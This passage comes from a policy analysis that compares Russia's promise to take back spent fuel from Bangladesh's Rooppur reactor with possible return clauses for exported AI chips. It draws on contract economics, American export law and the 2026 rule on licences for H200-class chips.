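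At a workshop on Rooppur's tariff, power board officials asked for the project's total cost, including dismantling, and the plant's managers could not tell them. Mizanur Rahman, a former member of the energy regulator, estimated the cost at more than 8.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, including decommissioning and the return of the fuel. The project's official figure is about 4 cents. Returning the fuel can explain only a small part of that gap, so the argument over whether Rooppur is affordable is mostly about the construction bill.

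The timing of the price negotiation is a bigger problem than the likely price. Bangladesh agreed to the return before the reactor ran, as a return clause requires, but it will negotiate the price once the fuel is in its pools and only Russia is offering to take it. Bulgaria was in the same position in 1997. A buyer who leaves the price open until then loses much of the advantage of agreeing early.

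### The waste and the route

The agreement appears to leave the high-level waste with Russia, but Russia does not give every customer the same terms. Its spent fuel treaty with Belarus, which also has Russian-built reactors, provides for the return of radioactive waste to Belarus, according to FAOLEX's *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*. Whether Bangladesh must take waste back therefore depends on the wording of its own agreement.

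The physicists Ramana and Mian, in *The Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant*, doubted that the public would ever see that wording. They also asked whether Russia would take the plant's other radioactive waste, including the debris from dismantling it. It probably won't, because Russia's 2011 ban on importing radioactive waste exempts only spent fuel. The return agreement therefore protects Bangladesh from the most dangerous waste, but the country will need its own store for the rest.

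Bangladesh may disclose more about the Rooppur contract in its reports under the Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, which it joined in December 2025 (IAEA, 2026). Members report regularly on how they manage their spent fuel and waste, and Bulgaria's latest report gives the terms of its Soviet contract.

Fresh fuel reaches Bangladesh by air, but Osman said the spent fuel would leave by sea. The plant's components came from Russia by ship and then up the Padma River, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the spent fuel could go back by the same route. A sea route avoids the transit countries that held up Bulgaria's trains. But if ships came only every five to seven years, each collection would have to move 225 to 315 tonnes, eight to eleven times the load of the first Bulgarian train in 1998.

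Sanctions have already interfered with this route. In December 2022 a Russian ship under American sanctions had to turn away from Bangladesh while carrying equipment for Rooppur. Bangladesh then told Russia that it could send any ship except 69 under sanctions, according to UNB's *Rooppur NPP*. Russia could find other ships for ordinary cargo, but presumably it has fewer that can carry spent fuel. Sanctions on one of those could delay a collection by a year or more.

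Payment has been difficult too. In October 2022 Russia told Bangladesh to repay its loans in roubles instead of dollars. In April 2023 Bangladesh chose to settle a reported $318 million in Chinese yuan, because sanctions had made dollar payments impossible. A fee for taking back spent fuel would have to go through the same channels. Unless sanctions ease before the 2030s, the two governments may have to agree on a currency as well as a price.

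### Dependence on the lender

Russia built the plant, lent most of the money, supplies the fuel and has promised to take back the spent fuel. Hasan told The New Nation that other fuel suppliers were possible in theory but would need technical checks and regulatory approval. Bangladesh must start repaying the loan's principal in September 2028 and will probably still be paying in the 2040s, so the first fuel returns will come well within the repayment period.

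Russia may not collect the spent fuel from Rooppur. It left fuel it couldn't reprocess in Lithuania and apparently at Bushehr, and in 2014 it had no plant that could reprocess Rooppur's type either. Russia had leverage over Iran because it supplied the fresh fuel, but Bangladesh has no similar leverage over Russia. Bangladesh could withhold loan payments in protest, but Russia could respond by stopping fresh fuel deliveries, and the power station has only two years' supply.

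A new reactor order would give Bangladesh more leverage. Likhachev said in October 2026 that Rosatom was discussing another phase of large units at Rooppur. Bangladesh's energy minister had said in July that the country would build no more large nuclear plants. But Russia has a reason to keep its promise as long as it hopes he will change his mind.

### The change of government

Ramana and Mian also questioned whether such an agreement could last. "Deals can get broken, even between governments", they wrote, and this one has to hold for at least sixty years. They noted that sixty years earlier Russia was part of the Soviet Union and Bangladesh was East Pakistan. They considered the arrangement a bad bargain, in which Bangladesh borrows from Russia to buy a hazard and then pays Russia to help manage it. Officials have mostly answered doubts about the fuel by pointing to the two governments'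 commitment. According to Prothom Alo, Osman said at the signing in 2017 that the agreement was a long-term understanding between friendly countries and more than a business deal.

Hasina's government fell in August 2024 after a student-led uprising. That December, the anti-corruption commission began investigating her and her family, including over the alleged embezzlement of $5 billion connected to Rooppur, according to AFP's *Bangladesh calls for continued Russian nuclear collaboration* (2025). The interim leader, Muhammad Yunus, nevertheless kept the project. He met Likhachev in February 2025 and told him that Russia's support was very important.

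The change of government did lead to new loan terms. A protocol of July 2025 gave Bangladesh until 2027 to draw on the loan and postponed repayment of the principal. In January 2026 the interim government also approved a cost increase of about 23%, mainly because the taka had fallen against the dollar. There is no sign that either side reopened the return agreement. The government elected in February 2026 has also kept the project, and its prime minister, Tarique Rahman, has discussed it with Likhachev, according to Atom Media's *Rosatom CEO meets Bangladesh PM Tarique Rahman*.

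The agreement survived two changes of government in eighteen months, which is a fair test of whether new leaders would disown it. The test was easy, though, because keeping the promise required nothing of either side while the reactor had no spent fuel, and dropping it would have left Bangladesh with the waste. The Lowy Institute's *The half-life of Bangladesh's Russia deal* argues that dependence on Russian systems limits what any government in Dhaka can change, since the reactors need fuel and technical support. In May 2026, before the reactor had started, Hasan still cited the agreement with Russia as the long-term plan for the spent fuel, though he described it loosely as covering "reprocessing or return arrangements".

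## The economics of agreeing a return at sale or paying for it later

When Rooppur's first spent fuel is ready to leave, each government will consider whether it gains more from keeping the promise or breaking it. Economists have studied this problem mainly in contracts between firms, but much of what they found also applies to fuel and chips.

### When both sides want the return

Suppose the item is now due to go back. The buyer will send it if

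D + B + F − T > V

Here D is the deposit the buyer gets back, and B is any payment the supplier makes for the return. In a buyback, B is the whole price. B is negative if the buyer pays a fee, as Bulgaria did in 1998. F is the value of the future supply the buyer would lose by refusing, T is the buyer's cost of transport and paperwork, and V is what the item is worth to the buyer if the buyer keeps it.

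The supplier will accept the item if

R + L > C + D + B

R is the returned item's value to the supplier, L is what the supplier would lose by refusing it, such as later orders, and C is the cost of storing or processing it. D and B count against accepting the item because the supplier has to pay both.

For most owners of spent fuel, V is negative because keeping the fuel costs money. The buyer's condition then holds without a deposit, but the supplier may not be willing to take the fuel back. The Soviet Union took fuel back without charge while it expected R to cover C, and never collected Lithuania's fuel, for which R was too low. A working AI chip has a large V, so the buyer is likely to refuse to return it. The supplier's condition is also more complicated for chips, because the exporter has to handle the old chip while its government gets the security benefit. The government may therefore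 have to pay the exporter to take part.

If we add the two conditions together, D and B cancel out:

R + L + F > V + T + C

If returning the fuel or chips would make the supplier and buyer better off in total, some payment between them would make both willing, whatever they agreed at the sale. Otherwise, no payment between them would. A deposit held by the supplier only changes how large the later payment has to be.

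The sum changes if a bank or a government agency holds the deposit and the supplier never receives it, even when the buyer defaults. Buyer and supplier then jointly lose D if the return fails, so D goes on the left-hand side and drops out of the supplier's condition. A supplier that holds a large deposit has a reason to reject the returned item as damaged and keep the money.

### Why bargaining power shifts on delivery

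Before a sale, the buyer must accept the supplier's terms to get the item, but afterwards the supplier has only the buyer's promise. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, calls this kind of change the "fundamental transformation", in which parties who could choose among many partners before they signed become dependent on each other once they have invested. The economist Raymond Vernon called a similar pattern the "obsolescing bargain", in which mining and oil companies get good terms from a foreign government until they have built the mine or the wells, and worse terms after that.

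Delivery doesn't always weaken the supplier's bargaining position, and at Rooppur it has mostly weakened the buyer's. A chip exporter does lose leverage after delivery, as the mining company in Vernon's obsolescing bargain does once it has built the mine, because the chip keeps working without the exporter's cooperation.

The usual remedy is for each side to put something at risk in advance. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. He calls the thing at risk a hostage. A buyer's deposit is a hostage that gives the buyer a reason to comply and compensates the supplier if the item never comes back. It also deters some buyers who secretly plan to resell the chips, since they must expect to lose the money.

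Both sides have to commit because the supplier may break its promise too. Bangladesh holds no deposit from Russia, and the closest substitute is Russia's hope of further reactor orders.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the others and belong to the asset's owner. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer, then discovers that a further print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a further run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

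After an ordinary sale, the buyer holds the residual right to decide whether to return a chip. A buyback is an attempt to purchase that right later, when it may have become valuable. A return clause assigns it to the supplier as a specific right, and under a lease the supplier never gives it up.

In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides invest first and make the remaining decisions once they know how things have turned out. Grossman and Hart assume that both can then renegotiate at no cost and always reach the efficient result. Ownership therefore affects who profits from an extra print run, for example, but not whether it happens. This makes a return clause for chips less secure than it appears. If an old chip turns out to be worth more to the buyer than to the exporter, the buyer can pay the exporter to waive the clause, and both are better off. A government that wants the chip back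 for security reasons would have to keep the power to waive the clause for itself.

The assumption that parties can renegotiate efficiently is convenient for firms but poor for governments on bad terms. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) instead assumes that negotiations after the event are inefficient. If they are, the starting position matters a great deal, because the parties may waste much of the gain in haggling or never reach a deal. This strengthens the case for a take-back clause.

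Grossman and Hart were mainly interested in how ownership affects early investments that no contract can spell out. A take-back clause weakens the incentive to make such investments, because an owner who must hand a chip over after five years has little reason to look after it in the fifth. Poor upkeep matters to a supplier who wants to resell the chip, but not to one who only wants it out of the country.

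### Leasing and repurchase at a fixed price

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that a monopolist owning the entire stock of a good that never wears out would end up charging the competitive price. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains why. After selling to the keenest customers at a high price, the monopolist can earn more by cutting the price for everyone else. The keen customers foresee the cut and wait, so the monopolist can't sell at the high price.

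The supplier would do better if it could promise not to cut the price, but after the first sales it has no reason to keep the promise. One of several solutions Coase suggested is leasing, because customers on a lease stay in the market and a price cut would reduce the rent from all of them. Another, according to Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990) in *The Leasing Monopolist*, is an offer to repurchase the goods at a set price.

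Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, put the argument into a model with two periods. His later paper contains a numerical example with rental demand of 100 minus the quantity in each period, no interest, and production costs of $20 a unit in the first period and $10 in the second. A monopolist who rents makes 45 units that last, rents them out twice, and earns $4,050. One who has to sell makes 40 units, of which only half survive into the second period, then adds 35 more, and earns $3,725. The seller deliberately makes worse goods, because a shorter life is the only commitment it can offer. (A chip that stopped working after a fixed time would not need a return clause either.)

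Bulow notes in a footnote to *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* that a contract to repurchase every item at a fixed price after one period puts the seller in the same financial position as someone who rents the goods out. A sale with a return clause and a fixed refund is therefore very close to a lease, whoever holds the legal title in the meantime. In both cases the supplier gets the item back and bears the change in its value. If a new generation of chips makes the old one nearly worthless, the supplier takes the loss, whereas in an ordinary sale the buyer would.

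These results assume many small customers. The market for AI chips is closer to one with a few large customers, where Coase's prediction can fail and renting may not be more profitable than selling. But Bulow's point about who bears the change in value doesn't depend on the number of customers.

Companies have also used leases to control where old equipment goes, which is much closer to an export official's concern than monopoly pricing. Waldman (1997), in *Eliminating the Market for Secondhand Goods*, argues that this was one reason United Shoe, IBM and Xerox refused to sell some of their machines. If every machine comes back to the maker, there is no second-hand market. The American government challenged these policies on antitrust grounds. A court condemned United Shoe's in 1953, when the company had more than 75% of the shoe machinery market and offered 178 of its 342 machine types only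 on lease. IBM agreed in 1956 to offer its computers for sale. Wiley and colleagues think the United Shoe decision was wrong and most of the leasing was efficient. Still, a rule that chips may be exported only on lease would require a dominant chip maker to do what antitrust officials once tried to stop.

Commercial leases also tend to let the customer keep the item for a price. *The Role of Leasing Under Adverse Selection* finds that it is never in lessors' interest to set that price prohibitively high in every contract. A chip company writing its own leases would therefore probably sell some customers the right to keep the chips. If the government wants all the chips back, it has to forbid this option.

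### A chip sold for $30,000

Suppose a buyer would pay $30,000 for a chip that it can keep, everyone expects the chip to be worth $6,000 after five years, and the interest rate is 8%. These figures are illustrative and exclude transport, which is cheap for something this small.

If the buyer must give the chip up after five years without payment, it loses something worth $6,000 at that point. In today's money that is

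$6,000 ÷ 1.08⁵ = $4,083

With a take-back clause, the buyer will therefore pay about $4,080 less for the chip, or roughly $25,920. Without one, the supplier would collect the full $30,000 and could buy the chip back five years later for $6,000, which is also about $4,080 in today's money. So the clause costs the supplier about as much as a buyback that everyone expected.

Different people may pay in each case, though. With a take-back clause, the exporter pays through a lower selling price. With a buyback, whoever makes the offer pays, and for chips that would probably be a government.

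The two arrangements produce different results when the forecast is wrong. Suppose there is a one in three chance that demand for computing grows and the old chip is worth $12,000, and a two in three chance that it is worth only $3,000. The average is still $6,000, so the buyer wants the same discount. The table shows the results of a clause that courts can fully enforce, a clause backed only by a $7,000 deposit, and a later buyback.

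| Value of the chip after five years | Lowest buyback price | Supplier's saving from an enforceable clause, compared with a buyback | Buyer with only a $7,000 deposit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,000 | Returns the chip, and is $4,000 better off than if it kept it |
| $6,000 (as forecast) | $6,000 | 0 | Returns the chip, and is $1,000 better off |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | Keeps the chip, and is $5,000 better off than if it returned it |

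The third column averages zero at the stated odds, so an enforceable clause doesn't save the supplier money on average. It works as insurance, because the supplier has in effect paid $6,000 for the chip in advance through the discount. The buyer bears the rise if the chip turns out to be worth $12,000, and the supplier has overpaid if it turns out to be worth $3,000.

The deposit is much weaker protection. It brings the chip back when old chips are cheap but fails when they are expensive, which is when the chip is doing useful work and a government is most likely to want it. D and B have the same effect in the buyer's condition, so a $7,000 deposit brings back exactly the same chips as a $7,000 buyback offer. The deposit has the advantage of putting the buyer's own money at stake, while a buyback offer is better in that the supplier can raise it.

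To be safe, the deposit has to cover the highest value the chip might plausibly have, plus transport, less whatever future supply the buyer would lose:

D > highest V + T − F

If F is zero, the supplier needs a $12,000 deposit. An interest-free deposit of that size costs the buyer about $3,830 in lost interest, or 13% of the price of the chip. A deposit that earns 8% is cheaper, because $8,170 paid at sale grows to $12,000 in five years. The $7,000 deposit would have grown to only $10,290, so the buyer would still default.

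The supplier could ask the buyer to add to the deposit whenever the price of old chips rises. Such indexation is common in long contracts. *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* examines related problems, where one side can exploit the other because the deal has turned out unusually valuable. But the buyer would owe these top-ups after delivery, and a buyer willing to break the promise to return the chip will also be willing to default on the top-up.

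The risk of losing future supply can fill the gap more cheaply. If a buyer that keeps a chip loses its $7,000 deposit and access to new chips worth $6,000 to it, it loses $13,000 in total, so it returns the chip even when the chip is worth $12,000. The loss from being cut off, F, is probably smaller for chips than for reactor fuel, since an owner who can't buy new chips can go on using the old ones. F also depends on the buyer's other options, because a company that can buy similar chips from another country loses little when one supplier cuts it off.

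The table also assumes that the owner will sell for exactly what the chip is worth to it. An owner who knows how badly a government wants the chip can ask for more. If the government would pay up to $20,000 and the chip is worth $6,000 to its owner, any price in between leaves both better off. If they split the difference, the government pays $13,000. An enforceable clause prevents the owner from holding out for more, because the owner agreed to the terms when it bought the chip.

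The exporter may gain from hold-out even though it isn't a party to the buyback, because a buyer who expects to get $13,000 from a government in five years will pay more for the chip today.

Competition between owners would lower the price if the government needed only some of the old chips, but it probably wants all the chips in a particular country or company. If it buys in stages and raises its offer every year, owners will wait for the next offer, much as Coase's customers wait for a price cut. Liski and Montero (2022) discuss a formal version of this problem, in which a single buyer faces the owners of an exhaustible resource, though they dispute how far the parallel with Coase goes. A government that plans a buyback would do well to make one offer with a closing date and keep to it, but that is hard if owners still hold some of the chips it most wants.

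### The case for buying later

Most exported chips may never need to be recovered, because their buyers will use them as the licence allows until they wear out or become obsolete. A take-back clause still adds a cost to every sale, whereas a buyback costs money only when there are chips worth recovering.

Take 100 of the chips above, and suppose that ten of them end up somewhere that worries the exporting government. A clause on all 100 costs about $408,000 in discounts. Buying ten back at $6,000 each costs $60,000 five years later, or about $41,000 in today's money. Even if the owners hold out for the full $20,000 that the government is willing to pay, the cost is about $136,000, a third of the cost of the clause. More generally, waiting is cheaper as long as

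share of chips to recover × buyback price < $6,000

At $20,000 a chip, waiting is cheaper unless the government needs to recover more than 30% of them.

This comparison assumes the supplier scraps the chips it takes back. If it can resell them safely for $6,000 each, it recovers the discount, and the clause costs little beyond transport and administration. But safe resale is less likely for chips than for cars, because the exporting government also has to accept the next owner.

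Waiting also lets the supplier learn more about how useful the chips are after five years, which countries have become hostile, and which companies break the rules. A government that fixes its terms at sale might pay to recover chips nobody wants and set the deposit too low for the ones that matter. Deposits also tie up the money of buyers who would never have caused trouble, and some of them will buy from a competitor that doesn't require one.

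I find this argument strong on cost, but it depends on the government being able to act on what it learns.

 

Owners have no duty to report where the chips are, so the government may not find the ones it wants to buy back. Owners who accept an offer tend to be the ones who value the chips least, so a company that earns a lot from using its chips for something forbidden is the least likely to sell. An offer above the market price may also attract chips from countries that were never a concern.

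Even a willing owner doesn't remove the need for a legal basis, as the late removal of Soviet research-reactor fuel showed.

A supplier can get some of the advantages of both approaches by reserving a right to recall the chip at a price fixed at sale. Suppose the recall price in the example is $6,000. The buyer loses from a recall only if the chip turns out to be worth $12,000, and the loss is then $6,000. The chance of that is one in three, so the expected loss is at most $2,000, or about $1,360 in today's money, compared with $4,080 for a compulsory return. The supplier can wait to see which chips matter, and owners can't hold out for more than the agreed price.

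The recall price also makes default less attractive. Together with a $7,000 deposit, it gives the buyer $13,000 for returning a chip worth $12,000. The supplier would still need to know where the chip is, and the right to recall it would need an end date so that the buyer could plan. Because a supplier with only a right to recall can refuse the item, the arrangement would suit chips but not spent fuel.

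## Return conditions in American export law and in AI chip licences

American companies can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires each agreement to give the United States a right to demand their return. Two other provisions, on temporary exports and on donated weapons, also require goods to come back. The published rules for AI chip licences have no equivalent, though the Commerce Department could probably add one.

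### Nuclear material after a breach

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires each nuclear cooperation agreement to give the United States "the right to require the return of" nuclear materials and equipment supplied under it. The right also covers special nuclear material produced with those supplies, including the plutonium in spent fuel. The United States can use this right if the other country detonates a nuclear explosive device, or terminates or abrogates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

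A country that uses the fuel as agreed can therefore keep it indefinitely, and even after a breach the United States does not have to ask for it back. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, quotes the American negotiator Nicholas Burns, who in 2007 called the right to demand the fuel's return "a choice" and "not automatic".

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the United States halted nuclear exports to it a few years later (Kerr, 2011, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*). Congress wrote the present requirements in March 1978, too late for the Indian case. It also told the President to renegotiate the agreements already in force and to seek the same terms for material already delivered. The governments that had received this material already had what they needed from those deliveries, though many still wanted American fuel.

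The United States later negotiated a new agreement with India that contained a weaker right of return. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out, in a chart comparing the agreement with American law, that the text does not specify which circumstances allow a return. The text also appears to limit the right to the one-year notice period before the agreement ends, which no other such agreement does. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, accepted that the right existed but said that cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly". The chart also quotes the opposite view, that the agreement gives a clear right in every case the Act requires, including a nuclear test. If India tested again, the two governments could first argue about whether the right applied.

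The right is common, but the United States seems never to have used it, and the trigger may never have occurred in a country bound by it. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) notes that no agreement in force relies on a presidential exemption from the section 123 requirements, although a 2006 law exempted cooperation with India from some of the Act's terms.

Section 123 does not require a right of return in agreements with the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include China. A chip law that copied section 123 word for word would therefore give the United States no right of return against China.

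The right to require a return is part of an agreement between governments, and it is not among the criteria that Kerr and Nikitin list for individual nuclear export licences. The buyer's government accepts it before any company ships anything. No law requires a comparable agreement before a company can export AI chips.

### Goods sent abroad for a short time

The second provision applies to exporters who do not intend to sell the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports of AI chips, allows companies to export some controlled items without applying for a licence if they meet set conditions. *License Exceptions* includes such an exception for temporary exports, 15 CFR 740.9. The exporter must return the items "no later than one year after the date of export" unless they are used up or destroyed in normal use.

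The time limit makes this the clearest of the three triggers. An exporter who wants more time must apply at least 90 days before the year ends, and the bureau can extend the stay to four years from the original export. An exporter who decides to sell the item abroad needs a licence, as for any other sale. The exception does not cover goods that a customer has already ordered or that the exporter intends to lease or rent out abroad, so a chip company could not use it to run a leasing business.

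Exporters can use the exception to send AI chips to China and a number of other countries only for inspection, testing, calibration or repair, not for a trade fair, for instance. A company that sends an AI chip to China for repair this way must bring it back within a year. American law already requires some AI chips to return, but only chips that have not been sold.

This duty to return the item is easy to carry out because it falls on a company within reach of American courts, which usually still owns the item and wants it back. The bureau can also check compliance. For example, news organisations that take equipment to countries such as Cuba or North Korea must send it a packing list with the expected dates of departure and return. It is unclear how often the bureau has punished anyone for a late return.

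The same regulations let the bureau stop an export at any stage and, if a shipment is already on its way, order "the return or unloading of the shipment at any port of call". The bureau cannot use that power to recover chips that are already in the customer's data centre.

### Donated weapons that nobody needs

Section 505 of the Foreign Assistance Act covers military equipment that the United States gives away. Before receiving any, a country must agree that it "will return to the United States Government" articles that are "no longer needed for the purposes for which furnished", unless the President consents to some other disposal.

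This condition is the closest of the three to an end-of-life return, but the statute does not name anyone to decide when a country no longer needs a weapon. The recipient can presumably keep the weapon by claiming to still need it. An owner of AI chips could make the same claim for as long as the chips worked.

The penalties also do not cover keeping an idle weapon in a guarded warehouse. The United States must end assistance after a substantial violation, but the statute lists only three kinds: using the equipment for an unauthorised purpose, passing it to others without consent, and failing to keep it secure. The recipient does have to allow continuous American observation, so officials have a way to find out that the weapon is idle.

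The rules on disposal are stricter. The President cannot approve a transfer to another country unless the United States would supply that country itself. If the recipient sells the equipment, it must pay the net proceeds to the United States, so it has little reason to sell. It is unclear how much has been returned under section 505, and a low figure would prove little, because the President can approve other ways of disposing of the equipment.

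| | Nuclear supplies (section 123) | Temporary exports (15 CFR 740.9) | Donated weapons (section 505) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must return the goods | The buyer's government, if asked | The American exporter | The recipient government |
| Trigger | A nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards | The passing of time | The recipient no longer needs them |
| Deadline | None in the statute | One year, or up to four with permission | None |
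| How the goods can lawfully stay | The United States does not ask | The exporter obtains a licence | The President consents |
| Enforcement | No known use | Unclear | Unclear |

### What a licence for H200-class chips requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the most detailed public terms for AI chip sales to China. It took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading accelerator, and comparable or weaker chips such as AMD's MI325X. To qualify, a chip must fall below limits on its processing speed and on how fast it exchanges data with its memory.

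Before the rule, the bureau presumed it would refuse applications to send such chips to China or Macau. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter supplies a list of certifications, but it can still refuse. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

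The volume cap works as follows. The exporter adds up the computing power of all the chips of that model it has shipped to customers in the United States since sales began, and its exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of that total. Because both sides of the sum concern the same model, this comes down to a count of chips:

Chips allowed to China and Macau = 0.5 × chips shipped to American customers so far

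If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s in the United States, it could send up to 400,000 to China. The allowance grows with American sales of the chip, so it stops growing once American customers move on to newer models. The cap counts chips exported rather than chips still in China. Returning a chip would apparently not make room for another, so the cap gives exporters no reason to collect old ones.

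The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. These terms protect American buyers and have little to do with how the Chinese buyer behaves.

A laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale has to test every shipment before it leaves the country. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip, and it confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated. This would detect a chip with a false specification, but not one that later ends up with the wrong user.

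The end-use terms come closest to addressing the concerns behind a return clause. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips remotely. The exporter also gives the bureau a list of intended remote users in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and describes the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not named in the application without the bureau's agreement.

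The rule does not cover what happens to the chips when they are old. The bureau will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by whatever methods it chooses, but it sets no date after which the buyer must stop using the chips, report on them, return them or destroy them.

The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, and the bureau still presumes that it will refuse permission to resell the chips within China. A buyer can therefore keep an H200 for as long as it works, but probably cannot lawfully sell it to another Chinese company. An owner that obeys the rule can get almost nothing for a chip it has stopped using, so a modest payment could be enough to get the chip back. An owner willing to sell illegally would compare that payment with the black-market price.

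### The government's share of sales

The government does take money from these sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold to China, and in December President Trump announced that the H200 could go there if the United States received 25%. The January rule does not require a share of revenue. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the new policy came alongside higher American tariffs on chips in the same performance class.

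The tariff is probably how the government collects its share. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, but the rule requires testing in the United States, so they have to enter the country before they go to China. A 25% tariff on a chip with a customs value of $30,000 would be $7,500. This is more than the $7,000 deposit in the earlier example, but it gives the buyer no reason to return the chip, because the government keeps the money either way.

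The law may explain the indirect route. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. A refundable deposit paid to the government might face the same objections. A deposit held by the exporter or a bank would be safer.

### The diffusion rule and location checks

The Biden administration had planned a much broader system. Its diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how much computing power companies could export to most countries. According to PRIA's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, an automated summary of the rule, exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule's terms by 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

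However, an announcement does not remove a regulation. On 7 December 2025, the regulations still listed two licence exceptions created by the diffusion rule. Unless the department has since withdrawn the text, exporters are relying on a promise not to enforce it, and a later administration could try to revive it. A return clause that has to last five years or more would need a firmer basis than a policy announcement.

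Proposals for location checks have had more support. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended looking into them. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would allow advanced chips to be exported only if their location can be verified, and would require exporters to report chips that have moved from their approved location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delay. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is still in the approved region, but it can't always locate a missing one.

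A location check would help with a return clause by showing the exporter which chips the buyer still has, but the buyer could pass every check and still refuse to return them. The January rule does not require location checks.

### How firm the negative finding is

No licence, bill or proposal requiring exported AI chips to be returned or destroyed at end of life seems to have become public by December 2026. This is certain only for the January rule, whose text contains no such term. The department keeps individual licences confidential, so one could include such a condition without outsiders knowing. Members of Congress and research groups have also published many ideas for controlling chips, and a thorough search could well find a similar proposal. The safer conclusion is that published American chip policy does not include a return condition.

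### The power to impose a return condition

The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The January rule summarises the Act as allowing the department to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, to require licences, and to take "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA" that no other law prohibits. The summary does not mention returns.

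There is still a strong case that the department has the power to require return. It can refuse a licence for an H200 altogether, so it can presumably grant one on condition that the chip comes back. Its regulations already require temporary exports to be returned. The Act also exempts rules made under it from the usual public notice and comment, and the January rule took effect on the day it was published. A return condition could take effect just as quickly, but the next administration could drop it as easily. Section 123's requirements are harder to avoid, because if the President exempts an agreement from them, the agreement can take effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it.

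The power is much weaker for chips already abroad. The department can object if the owner of an H200 sells or moves it, but an owner who keeps using the chip as the licence allows is not exporting or transferring anything. Without a return term in the original licence, the department seems to have no legal basis for demanding the chip and would have to offer to buy it back. Licences also normally expire after four years, so a return term would have to state that it outlasts the licence.

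### Enforcing it against a buyer abroad

The American exporter is the easiest party to punish. A civil fine under the Act can reach $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value if that is higher, and deliberate violations can lead to prison. But the exporter no longer has the chip. If the buyer refuses to return it, fining an exporter that has done everything it could would be unfair and would probably make companies reluctant to sell under such licences. Officials could reasonably hold the exporter to narrower duties, such as demanding the chip on time, reporting a refusal and stopping further sales.

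The department's main way to punish the foreign buyer is to cut off its supplies. It can put the company on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to send it controlled American goods. This penalty is the loss of future supply, F, in the economic model, and it does little against a company that can buy through an intermediary.

A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an American export regulation, since courts generally don't enforce other countries' public law. It might hear a claim that the buyer broke a private contract to return the chips, so the duty to return them has to be in the sales contract as well as the licence. Even then, the Chinese government could forbid the buyer to comply. American officials could seize chips that passed through the United States or a cooperative country, but an owner who wants to keep the chips has no reason to send them there.

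The buyer's own government is the only party that can make an unwilling company give up its chips. Sections 123 and 505 both place the duty on a government for goods that stay in its territory. The United States could ask a friendly country that wants many chips for a similar promise, and would have the most leverage before the first delivery. China seems much less likely to agree to collect chips from its own companies and send them to the United States.

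## How a return clause for AI chips would work and where it would fail

A chip licence could copy the wording of a nuclear return clause, but it would have to put pressure on the chip's owner rather than the supplier. The main risk with spent fuel is that the supplier does not collect it, whereas a chip exporter has to make an unwilling owner return the chip.

### How chips differ from spent fuel

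Reactor fuel becomes a weapons concern only with use, as plutonium builds up in it, so taking it back afterwards removes most of the danger. An AI chip is most dangerous when it is new and few competitors have anything better. It calculates just as fast in its fifth year, but newer chips are much faster by then, so a government that collects it after five years has already accepted the period of greatest risk.

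An AI chip is also much easier to hide than a spent fuel assembly, because it fits in a suitcase while the assembly has to travel in a heavy shielded cask. Its owner can return a broken chip or a cheaper model with a copied label in its place. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), which argues for renting chips out instead of selling them, cites reports that tens or even hundreds of thousands of American AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

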